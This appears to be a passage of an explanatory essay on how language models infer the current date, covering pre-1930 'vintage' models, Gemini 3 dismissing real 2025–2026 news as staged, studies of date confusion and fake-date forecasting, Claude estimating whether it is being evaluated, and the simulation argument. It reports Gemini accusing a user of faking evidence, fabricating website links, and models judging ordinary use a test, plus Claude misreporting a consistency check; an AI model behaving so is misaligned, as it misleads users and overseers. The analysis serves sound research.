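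For an ordinary assistant, the two dates normally match because developers train it to speak as an AI system answering now. They differ only when someone asks for a story. A vintage model's default character comes from old books, so its dates can differ without such a request.

The argument from being a machine is only about when the computer is running. The man from Virginia is not a machine, so within his own story he would be right to reject the first premise. He would be 74 in 1930 and 170 in 2026, so his age rules out his living in 2026, but not the computer running then. A model that distinguished the two dates could reply that the character lives in about 1930 and that the machine producing his words is running at some later, unknown time.

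### Forecasting the conversing machine from 1930

The second premise is easier to defend. The most advanced office machines of 1930 sorted punched cards and added columns of figures, so a model that knew about them would have good reason to think that no machine of the time could hold a conversation. But to get from "after 1930" to an estimate of the current year, the model has to forecast when such machines would become possible.

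Suppose someone with 1930 knowledge gives machines that can converse a 20% chance of first appearing in each of three fifty-year periods and a 40% chance of never appearing. Learning that one is such a machine rules out "never", which raises the chance for each period to a third. The model may be running well after the first such machines appeared, so suppose also that it is equally likely to be running in the period when they appeared or in the next one.

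| Period | First machines, as forecast in 1930 | First machines, given that one exists | Date of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1980 | 20% | 33% | 17% |
| 1981–2030 | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| 2031–2080 | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| 2081–2130 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Never | 40% | 0% | None |

The result covers two centuries. Its median, the end of 2030, is close to the truth only because of the numbers chosen. If the forecaster had expected everything fifty years later, the median would have been 2080. With any reasonable choice of numbers, the present is probably decades after 1930, and naming a single year would be a mistake.

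Forecasts from talkie give little reason to trust it with this step. When asked what the world would be like in 2026, it described steamships linking London and New York in ten days and a continent covered in iron railroads, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. The model also called a second world war unlikely, yet Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* describes another user's test in which it predicted one for 1936.

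The slow steamships also suggest that the model may not be reasoning from 1930 at all. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that 1930 is the last year of talkie's text and that much of the text is older. Futurism quotes another of talkie's answers, that films with sound would never replace silent ones and were for the moment chiefly a novelty. That was a common view in 1927 or 1928, but by the end of 1930 Hollywood had almost stopped making silent films. A model that forecasts from an outdated picture of the present will also misjudge how close engineers were to anything new.

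Better knowledge of the technology narrows the range considerably. In 1950 Alan Turing, who had working computers to judge from, predicted that in about fifty years a machine could fool an average questioner for five minutes nearly a third of the time. ChatGPT came out 72 years later, in 2022. Nobody in 1930 had a programmable electronic computer to extrapolate from.

### What the prompt and the old text give away

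The prompt can also contain clues to the date, such as a mention of an unfamiliar war or president. Levine and colleagues measured how poorly talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Its predictions were worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A model can therefore use this kind of error to tell 1925 from 1965, but hardly to tell 1965 from 2005.

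Computer code is another sign of a later period. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models a standard programming test in Python, a language from 1991, with a few sample programs in each prompt. With a hundred attempts at each problem, the models solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to a sample. In one case, talkie reversed a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. Such a model has no experience of computers, but it could notice that people have developed an elaborate notation for instructing something to manipulate text. Nothing in its training text looks like that, so the year is probably well after 1930, though the model can't tell whether such a notation belongs to 1960 or 2060.

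The year a user asks about can be evidence of the current date. A person in 1930 who wondered about the distant future would probably ask about 2000 or 2030. 2026 would be an odd choice, so a question about what the world will be like in 2026 suggests that it may be the current year.

The training text holds clues too, because machines copied it from paper. Levine and colleagues reproduce a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which carets and stray brackets break up every other word. No compositor in 1930 would have set it that way. Errors like these across a library of books suggest that a machine transcribed the pages, on a scale no one could have arranged in 1930. The errors also make training less efficient. In the developers' experiments, models trained on raw scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised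 that to 70%.

Some scanned copies of old texts include the name of the company that scanned them. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". A reader in 1930 would have known Google mainly as the surname of a comic strip character, so a vintage model could recognize the phrase as odd but could not date it. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and similar marks from their own collection. This cleaning makes a better historical model but also removes evidence the model could use to infer that it is one.

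Facts from later years that leaked into the training data are the most precise evidence. When asked about the American president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and gave his term as 1933 to 1937. It also listed three laws of the New Deal, his programme against the Depression, but misdated two of them. Levine and colleagues report that the 13-billion-weight version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The United Nations dates from 1945 and the two German states from 1949, so these facts move the earliest possible date forward by almost two decades without any forecasting.

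This temporal leakage has several causes. A library catalogue may give the wrong year for a modern book, and a later edition of an old book may contain a new introduction or footnotes. Modern scanning software can also insert modern facts when it transcribes a damaged page. Levine and colleagues built a program to discard documents containing anachronisms, but it missed some.

A model that treated its latest fact as current news would estimate the year as about 1949, which is 77 years too early if the year is 2026. It could improve the estimate by comparing how much it can recall about each period. Its knowledge drops sharply after 1930, with only scattered facts from the next two decades. If its training data had fully covered the years up to 1949, it would recall the 1940s about as well as the 1920s. Training data usually covers the last few months before a cutoff thinly, but that cannot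 explain two decades of sparse coverage. The most likely explanation is that someone tried to exclude everything after 1930 and missed some of it. The model could then infer that the cutoff is artificial and that the present is later than the leaked facts.

Even perfect filtering would leave traces of later years, because people preserve what later generations care about. Evans described this as a shadow that the future casts on old text. A collection made in 2026 may hold more about an inventor who was obscure in 1925 but later became famous than any library did at the time. It is hard to see how a model could use this, since it has no record of 1925 unaffected by later selection to compare against.

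### Why the text stops in 1930

Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright had expired on works published up to then. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, likewise gives 1 January 1931 as the current US copyright cutoff. Copyright on works of that age lasts 95 years, counted to the end of the calendar year, so works from 1930 entered the public domain on 1 January 2026 and those from 1931 will follow on 1 January 2027. If a developer always used the newest text the law allowed, a cutoff at the end of 1930 would point to exactly 2026.

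A vintage model's training text could cover only the copyright law of its time. Under the Copyright Act of 1909, protection lasted 28 years from publication, and the owner could renew it once for another 28, for a maximum of 56 years. Under that rule, a book published on 31 December 1930 would have entered the public domain on 31 December 1986. If a model identified where its training text ended, guessed that copyright explained the cutoff, and applied the 1909 rule, it would conclude that it was running in late 1986 or soon after. It would be right that the present was long after 1930, but its estimate would be about forty years too early.

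The error arises because Congress later extended the copyright term for older works, to 75 years in 1976 and to 95 in 1998. A careful reasoner in 1930 might have allowed for another extension, because the maximum had already risen from 28 years to 42 in 1831 and to 56 in 1909. Another 14-year extension would have moved the estimate to the end of 2000.

The inference also fails when the developer had some other reason for the cutoff, as other vintage models show:

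| Last year of text | Free under the 56-year maximum | Free under the 95-year term | Model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 (TypewriterLM) | By the end of 1969 | January 2009 | June 2026 |
| 1930 (talkie) | By the end of 1986 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
| 1946 (the latest Ranke-4B) | By the end of 2002 | January 2042 | 2025 |

Luo and colleagues ended their training data at 1913 because the First World War began the next year, so even the modern rule gives a date 17 years too early for TypewriterLM. For the latest Ranke-4B, the rule gives a date that is still in the future, so the Zurich team clearly did not wait for American copyrights to expire.

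Copyright doesn't even give a firm earliest date for the present when a model's training data stops in 1930. Owners had to apply for renewal and most did not, so much of what appeared in 1930 was in the public domain by the end of 1958. American court decisions were never under copyright. Copyright is useful as a clue mainly because it would explain a gap of several decades between the training data and the present, which ordinary developers' habits would not explain.

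### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a vintage model can infer from being a machine that it is running long after its text ends. The closest thing is Duvenaud's remark, reported by Futurism, that talkie has no system prompt and, as far as the developers can tell, is not yet capable enough to work out its own cutoff by introspection. Not knowing its cutoff would prevent talkie from using the copyright clue, but would not rule out the argument from being a machine, which requires only that conversing machines be absent from everything the model has read.

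A researcher could describe the machine to the model in the vocabulary of 1930, ask for probabilities over a range of dates, and compare the answers with those to a prompt about a human letter writer. A later estimate from talkie alone would be hard to interpret, because leaked knowledge of the 1940s could produce the same result. Ranke-4B would allow a better comparison because its versions differ mainly in where their text ends. If each version gave the last year of its text, the answers would range from 1913 to 1946 even though all the runs took place on the same day. If the versions reasoned from being machines, all should give dates well after their own cutoffs. The 1946 version might predict conversing machines soonest, because its text may include the first newspaper reports of the electronic computer ENIAC, from February 1946.

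## When a model suspects the date is staged

A vintage model may fail to notice that decades have passed. A current assistant can make a different mistake and conclude that a user has made up the date, even when the date is correct and the user gives good evidence for it. Google's Gemini models have done this since at least April 2025. They write out some reasoning before they answer, so users have been able to see how they reach that conclusion.

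### Gemini 3 in November 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, its pretraining data ran only through 2024, and it took 2024 to be the present. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. By his account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it. It claimed that he had made the evidence with generative AI, and it listed supposed signs of fakery in real Wikipedia entries and in the thumbnails of real search results.

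Karpathy then realized he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the news and changed its answer. It wrote, "My internal clock was wrong," and apologized for gaslighting him. It also confirmed the headlines he had shown it, including Warren Buffett's investment in Google's parent company and the delay of the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with outdated instructions, so his case alone is weak evidence about the released model. But the mistake is older than Gemini 3. In April 2025, a user posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum. The user had noticed that the model's reasoning described dates in 2025 as far in the future and attributed them to a faulty computer clock. When the user pointed this out, the model apologized, then described 3 April 2025 as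 about a year away.

### Real news treated as fiction

The released version of Gemini 3 had the same trouble even with search turned on. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), the blogger Jeff Kaufman compares several of its answers from February 2026 with the reasoning behind them. When he asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini 3.0 Pro correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it treated the search results as satire or an alternate reality because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. When he asked which language models were the most advanced, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional, although Kaufman was using GPT-5.2 at work.

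The objection to a second Trump term is odd, because the election took place in November 2024. If the model's data ran through 2024, they included the result, but probably much less text about it than about earlier elections, because any training set has relatively little text about its last months.

Kaufman also asked about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* after Kirk's assassination. The model concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that somebody was testing how it handled invented scenarios. It took the correct date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence.

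Kaufman says that Gemini used a lot of computation on these theories but nearly always gave a reasonable answer in the end. That makes the mistake easy to miss. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes a similar case in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. When she asked Gemini 3 to edit her nonfiction, its reasoning treated the work as a story set in an imagined November 2025, partly because the work mentioned GPT-5, but its edits gave no hint of this.

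Sometimes the mistake does harm the user. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes accepting the model's offer to add references to a website. The model made up the links, which all led to error pages, and then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future.

Blair also reported on LessWrong that Gemini 3 mistook ordinary use for a test. It often put the probability that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. During a casual coding task that needed no search, its estimates of the chance that it was being tested ranged from 10% to 65%. These figures come from one user, and asking a model whether it is being tested may raise its estimate. But the wide range suggests that the model had no stable estimate.

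### Why the reasoning fails

Bayes' rule shows where such reasoning goes wrong. Suppose a prompt gives a date after the model's cutoff and includes news that is unfamiliar but coherent. If the date is true, such news is very likely, say 0.9, because things go on happening after the data end. If the date is staged, it is less likely, say 0.3, because many people who stage a date won't bother to invent news to go with it. If *p* is the probability of staging before the model considers the news, the probability afterwards is:

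0.3*p* ÷ (0.3*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*))

A model that starts with a 5% probability that the date is false ends at 0.015 ÷ 0.870, or 1.7%. A model that starts at 98% ends at 0.294 ÷ 0.312, or 94%. Both update correctly on the news, but the second is still almost sure that the date is false.

A model can start with a 98% probability that a later date is staged, even if it assumes staging is uncommon, when it thinks it is very unlikely to be running after its cutoff. Suppose that 5% of prompts carry a staged date later than the cutoff and the other 95% carry the true date. A model that assumes it is running after its cutoff will expect all the true dates to be later than the cutoff too, so when it sees a later date, it assigns a 5% probability to staging. A model that uses the same staging rate but sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is running after its cutoff will expect fewer than 1 prompt in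 1,000 to carry a true later date and 50 in 1,000 to carry a staged one. When it sees a later date, it therefore assigns a probability of about 98% to staging.

The model is wrong to treat a date after its cutoff as improbable, since almost every run of a released model happens after its cutoff. If it corrected this assumption, it could accept the date in nearly every prompt without changing its estimate of how often people stage dates.

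Even a model that starts out 98% sure the date is staged should become less sure as it sees more evidence that the date is real. If each new piece of evidence is three times as likely when the date is real as when it is staged, four independent pieces lower the probability of staging to 38%. Karpathy showed Gemini a lot of evidence, but its conclusion didn't change. This may be partly because the evidence wasn't independent. Someone who forges one article will probably forge the next, so ten articles from the same person are little more evidence than one. But Gemini also examined genuine pictures for signs of forgery, found some, and counted them as proof, which no starting probability can justify. If it would have found such signs in any picture, they weren't evidence of forgery.

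The search results were better evidence because Karpathy didn't supply them. If the chance of having a search tool that returned matching news were 1% in a staged run and 90% in a run with a true date, the results would lower the probability of staging from 94% to 15%. The probability falls this far only if the model considers simulated search results rare. In Kaufman's examples, Gemini assumed that they were common, so searching didn't settle whether the date was real.

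Gemini's reasoning also relied on how surprising the news was. After Karpathy turned on search, it called several things wild, including the chipmaker Nvidia's $4.54 trillion value. But surprise alone is not evidence of staging. If a piece of news had a 1 in 20 chance of coming true, it counts against the date only if someone inventing a false present would have had a greater than 1 in 20 chance of choosing it. People inventing a false present may well prefer dramatic events, which would justify a little extra suspicion of dramatic news. A model should also expect a year of real history to include several events it would have thought unlikely.

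### Where the habit comes from

Later models in the Gemini 3 family still make this mistake. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team published *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, which examines what it calls date confusion in Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning.) The team gave models 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, and had another model count how often the answer or reasoning expressed doubt that it was 2026.

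To find the cause, the team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model that does not show the behaviour. The fine-tuned model doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses to those prompts, but not when the responses came from Olmo or from the Chinese models GLM and Kimi. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same each time, so the difference came from the responses.

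Only about 5 to 10% of the prompts mentioned dates, but training on Gemini's responses to those prompts and Olmo's responses to the rest was enough to cause date confusion. The reverse was enough to prevent it. However, removing the date prompts altogether and keeping Gemini's responses to the rest hardly reduced the confusion. The researchers suggest that the confusion fits the rest of Gemini's persona well enough to return when nothing in training contradicts it. So a developer probably has to include examples that handle later dates correctly, not just remove the ones that don't.

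This weakens Blair's guess that the cause was too much reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards good results) on tasks that resembled tests. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the preceding post by the same Google DeepMind team, reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits come from pretraining and fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Her guess could still be partly right, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its responses after finishing its own training, and reinforcement learning may have shaped them.

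A reader's comment on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests that training models to resist prompt injection might also make them too suspicious of strange facts that are true. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. These attacks often rely on convincing the model of something strange about its situation. Nobody seems to have tested whether the training has this effect.

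Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* describes a related tendency. It warns developers that if a prompt describes a scenario that contradicts real-world facts, such as one in which crabs have never existed, the model may go back to its training data. True news from after the cutoff can contradict the training data just as much as such a scenario does.

The DeepMind team compared Gemini with a few open models but did not test the current Claude models or any Gemini model newer than 3.1 Pro. One commenter on the post briefly tested Google's open Gemma models against Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and found that the Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than Qwen did. The problem may therefore extend beyond Google's models, although that test was too limited to show how far.

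### False dates in economic forecasting

A model would also be wrong never to suspect a staged date, because people do stage dates, often for mundane reasons. Economists, for example, normally judge a forecasting method by pretending to be in the past. They fit a statistical model to data up to, say, 2005, forecast 2006, and compare the forecast with what happened, then move forward a quarter and repeat.

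A language model doesn't fit this procedure, because its developer trains it once, on text that already describes what happened. A clean test could use only forecasts made after the model's release, but few economic figures have come out since then. Training a separate model for every past year is expensive, and the researchers who have tried it have had to use much smaller models. Many forecasters therefore tell a modern model that it is 2005 and instruct it to ignore what it has learned about later years.

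In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Eliseev and Seleznev of the Bank of Russia tested whether models can follow that instruction. They wrote pairs of prompts with identical economic figures but different dates. One prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005, with a US interest rate of 3%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%, and asks for the interest rate a year later. It forbids using knowledge from after 15 May 2002, apart from the figures in the prompt. The other prompt in the pair has the same figures and the same ban, but gives the date as 15 February 2030. A model that ignored everything it knew from after May 2002 could not distinguish the two situations, so its forecasts should be the same apart from random variation.

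They did this for 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025, asking for forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. They used three open-weights models: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. They collected 100 forecasts for each prompt and compared the two sets statistically. In a second test, the ban began on the stated past date instead of three years before it. No model passed either test for any of the three quantities.

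The gaps were widest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Given the figures for November 2008, all three models forecast lower numbers with the real date than with the 2030 date. Their explanations usually treated the figures as the start of a recession when the date was real, and focused more on inflation when it was 2030. DeepSeek's explanations often didn't mention any forbidden event, and its argument for a recession looked sensible by itself. Only the comparison with 2030 suggested that knowledge of the crisis had affected it. Qwen3 used later knowledge more obviously in one response from the second test. Given a date in August 2008, it based its inflation forecast on the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

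A different date might change a forecast for reasons unrelated to forbidden knowledge. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the ban to August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the stated date as far as 2035. The forecasts still changed somewhat, and Qwen3's growth forecasts, for instance, depended on the month. In most cases these changes were much smaller than the difference between forecasts made with the real date and with 2030, so they probably explain only part of the result.

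A model trained on text from 2024 can't be running in 2005, so a prompt that gives 2005 as the present must be wrong, whether through staging or by accident. The model can't rule out 2030, because people can run open weights for as long as they like. Gemini's reasoning got this backwards when it treated a date after its cutoff as a warning sign. A model that recognizes a false date can still go along with it, as a forecaster who asks for a view from 2005 would want.

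The experiment shows that knowledge of later events can still influence a model given a staged date, though it did not test whether the models accepted the dates. Similarly, van Adrichem and colleagues found that a year in the prompt changed the year a model stated but hardly affected its verb tenses.

### Claude's estimate that it was being evaluated

Blair's figures for Gemini came with little explanation. Phelps got a fuller explanation from Claude Opus 4.7 when he asked it for the probability that their conversation was part of an evaluation. The model first guessed that evaluations make up 5 to 10% of its use in Claude Code. It treated the question as strong evidence of a test, because researchers ask such things far more often than programmers do. It counted the user's files, which recorded months of ordinary work, as evidence against a test, and settled on a probability of 0.35.

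Phelps then asked whether that was a real estimate or "a vibe". He told the model that testers run prompts like his thousands of times, while ordinary users send one roughly once, and asked what SIA would imply. The model guessed that there were between 1,000 and 100,000 such test prompts a year and between 10 and 100 ordinary ones. It took the ratio as 1,000 to one, which gives a 99.9% probability that the prompt was a test. With its own ranges, the ratio could be anywhere between ten to one and 10,000 to one, which puts the probability between 91% and 99.99%. The ratio also came largely from Phelps's question, so it is hardly independent evidence. SSA would give the same answer as SIA here.

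The model then narrowed the reference class to prompts that arrive with files like these, which testers on limited budgets would seldom invent, and endorsed 0.45. It was right to take the files into account, but the size of the correction is questionable. To get from odds of 1,000 to one down to a probability of 0.45, the files would have to be about 1,200 times as common among ordinary users who ask this question as among testers who do. Yet the same reply gave the model's answer as 0.35 with the files and 0.55 without them, a change that corresponds to a factor of only about 2.3.

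| Weight given to the files | Probability of a test with the files | Probability of a test without them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3, starting from the model's 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 2.3, starting from its count of prompts | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 1,200, starting from its count of prompts | 0.45 | 0.999 |

The model's answers are inconsistent. If the correct factor for the files is 2.3, narrowing the class should have left the probability at 0.998. If it is 1,200, the answer without the files should have been close to certainty. The model checked its figures and reported that they were consistent, but it only subtracted 0.20 from 0.55 to get 0.35, and it had calculated the 0.20 from 0.55 and 0.35.

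The cost of faking the files isn't strong enough evidence that the prompt is real. The model estimated that inventing such a history would cost more than about 95% of adversarial tests spend on a prompt. If the remaining 5% all included one, and every ordinary user had one, the files would reduce the odds of a test by a factor of 20, which still leaves the probability of a test at 98%. The model also counted replays of earlier conversations as test prompts, and a replay could include a real person's files at no extra cost.

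The narrowing was therefore justified, but its result looks convenient because it is close to the answer the model had already given. Phelps sees the exchange more favourably, as a model finding and correcting a flaw in its own reasoning. The model did notice that it had neglected the base rate, the overall frequency of tests among prompts like this one, but the correction it chose removed nearly all of the base rate's effect.

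The figure of 0.998 isn't necessarily right, since the count behind it was a guess. If the ratio were ten to one, files worth a factor of 12 would be enough to justify 0.45. A model in this position would do better to give a wide range and say which number it depends on. Phelps's conversation can't show which figure was best calibrated, partly because it isn't clear what the right answer was. He was probing the model and published the results, but he wasn't running a structured evaluation, and the model said it could hardly tell the two apart. Checking its calibration would take many conversations, each clearly known to be a test or not.

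### A test can have a true date

Even strong evidence that a conversation is a test is only weak evidence that the date is false. Most tests, such as those of arithmetic or programming, don't need a false date. If the probability that a model is in a test is 45%, and one test in 20 uses a false date, the probability that its date is staged for a test is a little over 2%.

Gemini's reasoning tended to merge the idea that it was being tested with the idea that what it saw was simulated. In the Charlie Kirk example, it decided that the unfamiliar news was simulated and concluded from this that it was being tested. The DeepMind experiment shows that a test can use genuine documents and a true date. A model given one of the 800 prompts would have been right to suspect a test, but wrong to infer that the year was not 2026.

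### Evidence that separates the hypotheses

Evidence helps a model tell a true date from a staged one only if it is more likely under one than the other. Much of what Gemini relied on doesn't help, because unfamiliar names, references to newer AI systems and a date after the cutoff are also normal in a genuine prompt. Material that would be hard to fake is more useful, especially when it comes from several sources that no single person controls. Whether anyone would have a reason to falsify the date also matters, because that affects how often dates are falsified.

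Such evidence may become less useful as consistent news and documents get easier to generate, because staged prompts will contain them more often. If the figure of 0.3 in the earlier example rose to 0.8, a model that started with a 5% probability that the date was staged would end at about 4.5% instead of 1.7%, and it would still be right to accept the date. A model that started at 98% would stay at about 98%. In a wholly simulated world, where one designer controls every source, coherence might not help distinguish a real date from a staged one at all, and the answer would depend almost entirely on how common such worlds are.

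## Whether a simulated past can be told from the real one

Even in a wholly simulated world, a mind can ask how many others are in its position and how many of them really live in the period they seem to live in. Philosophers have studied this question for people who might be living in a computer simulation. The same reasoning applies to a model that writes as a person of 1930 and has no sign that it is a machine. (If it did know it was one, it could rule out 1930 on that ground alone.)

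### The simulation argument

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argues that a far more advanced "posthuman" civilization might have enough computing power to run huge numbers of ancestor-simulations, detailed re-creations of its own past with conscious people in them. He estimates that simulating every human mind in history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, so it would need about a millionth of a second at most.

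The argument uses three quantities:

- *f*ₚ is the fraction of civilizations at our level that reach the posthuman stage.
- *f*ᵢ is the fraction of posthuman civilizations interested in running ancestor-simulations.
- *N* is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.

If each simulation contains as many people as the original history, the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is:

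*f*ₛᵢₘ = (*f*ₚ × *f*ᵢ × *N*) ÷ (*f*ₚ × *f*ᵢ × *N* + 1)

The 1 stands for each civilization's one real history. If 1% of civilizations reach the posthuman stage, 1% of those are interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations, the product is 100 and the fraction is 100 ÷ 101, or 99%. Bostrom thinks *N* would be extremely large, so at least one of three things must be true:

1. Almost no civilization at our level reaches the posthuman stage.
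2. Almost no posthuman civilization runs ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

He did not claim that the third is true. He suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three.

The argument assumes substrate-independence, the view that a mind can run on silicon as well as on brain cells. Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that copying a brain's computations in enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses, would produce experience. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) gives only a 10% probability that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had pointed out that if two conditions each have a 10% chance of being met, there is still a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated.

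The argument also needs a principle of indifference. If a fraction *x* of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your confidence that you are should be *x*. Bostrom compares this to a stretch of DNA with no visible effects. If 60% of people carry it and you haven't been tested, you should be 60% confident that you carry it, even though the carriers differ from you in many other ways. His principle applies to minds that are merely similar, so it is broader than Elga's, which covers only minds that can't tell which of them they are.

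Bostrom also argues from betting. If nearly everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets that they do, nearly everyone wins. He adds that if everyone lived in a simulation, you could be certain that you did, so your confidence should approach certainty as the fraction of people who are simulated approaches 100%. *Against Self-Location* (2024) disputes this kind of inference from certainty to near certainty, using the example of someone who is certain that she is not simulated. Her certainty may rest on the impersonal fact that no simulation could have experiences like hers. Once a few simulations can have them, she loses that reason and need not remain nearly certain. This objection doesn't affect the betting argument, which depends only on how many people would win.

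### Counting readers and runs

A vintage model simulates much less than a whole person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes language models as learning to simulate many characters during pretraining, with later training drawing out and refining one of them as the assistant. A model trained on old text can likewise simulate the character of a lawyer in 1930 without simulating his brain, his street or anyone else in his town.

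Suppose 10 million runs of such a model write as an educated person of 1930, and 200 million people in the real 1930 read comparable material. A mind that knew only that it was one of these 210 million, and considered each equally likely, would put its chance of being the model at 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%.

Counting each reader and each run once gives a ten-minute run the same weight as a human life. If each reader has 50 adult years and is awake for 16 hours a day, the readers together are awake for 35 million times as many minutes as the runs last. Most of those minutes fall outside 1930, when the readers would not think it was 1930. Counting only the minutes in 1930 still gives the readers about 700,000 times as many.

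| What the mind counts | Model | Readers | Chance of being the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs and people | 10 million | 200 million | 4.8% |
| Minutes over an adult life | 100 million | 3,500 trillion | 1 in 35 million |
| Waking minutes in 1930 | 100 million | 70 trillion | 1 in 700,000 |
| Times someone reads a certain question | 1 million | 200,000 | 83% |

Asking what year it is *now* is asking about a moment, so counting moments makes more sense than counting lives. But a reader spends most of her waking minutes on things like cooking and walking, which are nothing like a run, so it is better to count only moments that match the mind's current one. The last row does this for a written question about life in 2026, assuming that one run in ten receives it and one reader in a thousand comes across it once during 1930. The populations are the same in every row, so the answer depends almost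 entirely on what the mind counts.

The number of runs is also uncertain, especially to someone who knows only what was known in 1930. If no runs and 1.8 billion runs were equally likely, a head count would give a 45% chance of being the model under SSA and 82% under SIA.

### Eyes, memory and a body

The main objection to all these figures is that a reader has far more evidence than a run does. She sees the page and the room, feels her chair, and remembers breakfast and her childhood. A run of a text-only model has only its weights and its prompt. The reader should not count herself among the runs, however many there are, because none of them has the evidence she has.

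The run is not in her position either, but it can use this fact only if it considers what is missing. A model writing as a lawyer can describe a desk lamp and a wet street as well as a lawyer could. The description then becomes part of the text the model works from, so the lamp will probably still be there a page later. But a real lawyer can look up and count the panes in his window, while the model can only write a plausible number, and might write a different one if someone ran the same prompt again. A single run can't make that comparison, but if the model recognized that it had received only words and no image, it would have strong evidence that it was not a man sitting in an office in 1930.

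A full simulation could supply the missing evidence. Bostrom imagines simulators who fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks, and who edit the memory of anyone who notices a mistake. They could also skip part of a person's life and give her false memories of it. A simulated reader might then remember forty years of life after existing for only ten minutes. She could not learn from any observation that her 1930 was false, so she would have to judge by how common such simulations were.

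Bostrom also considers simulations of a single mind surrounded by "shadow-people", who are simulated only well enough to fool it. A chat with a vintage model resembles one of these, since it usually develops only one character. He estimates that most simulated people would live in single-mind simulations only if these were about 100 billion times as numerous as ancestor-simulations, because each ancestor-simulation contains a whole population.

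### Weatherson's criticism

In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), Weatherson grants for the sake of argument that conscious simulated people, whom he calls Sims, will far outnumber humans. He rejects only the inference that one's confidence in being a Sim should match the fraction of people who are Sims.

That step looks like an instance of a general rule that a person's confidence that she has a property should match the fraction of people who have it. The rule obviously fails for things a person knows about herself. Someone who knows she loves spaghetti westerns has no reason to doubt it just because few people love them. Weatherson argues that the rule still fails when it is limited to properties a person doesn't know whether she has.

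Weatherson's example is Rat, a perfectly rational woman. Last night she stubbed her toe while watching baseball, listening to bootleg recordings and thinking about Bostrom's argument, and she is almost sure that nobody else has had quite that experience. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had it or a Sim who has not. Since hardly anyone has had it, nearly all Sims are sumans and hardly any humans are. If more than 90% of people are Sims, more than 85% are sumans.

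Rat doesn't know whether she is a Sim, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman. Under the rule, she should be over 90% confident that she is a Sim and over 85% confident that she is a suman, so she must be at least 75% confident that she is both. Anyone who is both has never had the experience. Rat would therefore have to be at least 75% confident that last night's events never happened to her, although she knows they did.

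One might exclude "suman" from the rule as an artificial property. Weatherson replies that a purely formal test can't exclude it without also excluding "Sim", because each can be defined in terms of the other. He finds the rule more plausible as a constraint on what Rat should believe before she considers any evidence. To reach Bostrom's conclusion from there, her evidence as a whole would have to be equally likely whether she is a human or a Sim, and Weatherson gives three reasons to doubt this:

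- Her evidence may include more than her experiences. On some theories, seeing a real dagger gives her different evidence from seeing a simulated one, even if the two look the same. On another, her evidence is the stimulation of her eyes, and a Sim has no eyes.
- Each piece of evidence might be equally likely for humans and Sims without this being true of all the pieces together.
- Having no reason to think the evidence favours one side is not a reason to think it favours neither.

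He concludes that Rat may reasonably be very confident that she is human, though he doesn't claim that she must be.

Bostrom published a reply in 2005. On his website, *The Simulation Argument*, he says it shows that Weatherson misread the principle and did not answer Bostrom's arguments for it. Birch (2012) writes in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* that both agree the principle applies only before a person updates on evidence that bears on whether she is simulated.

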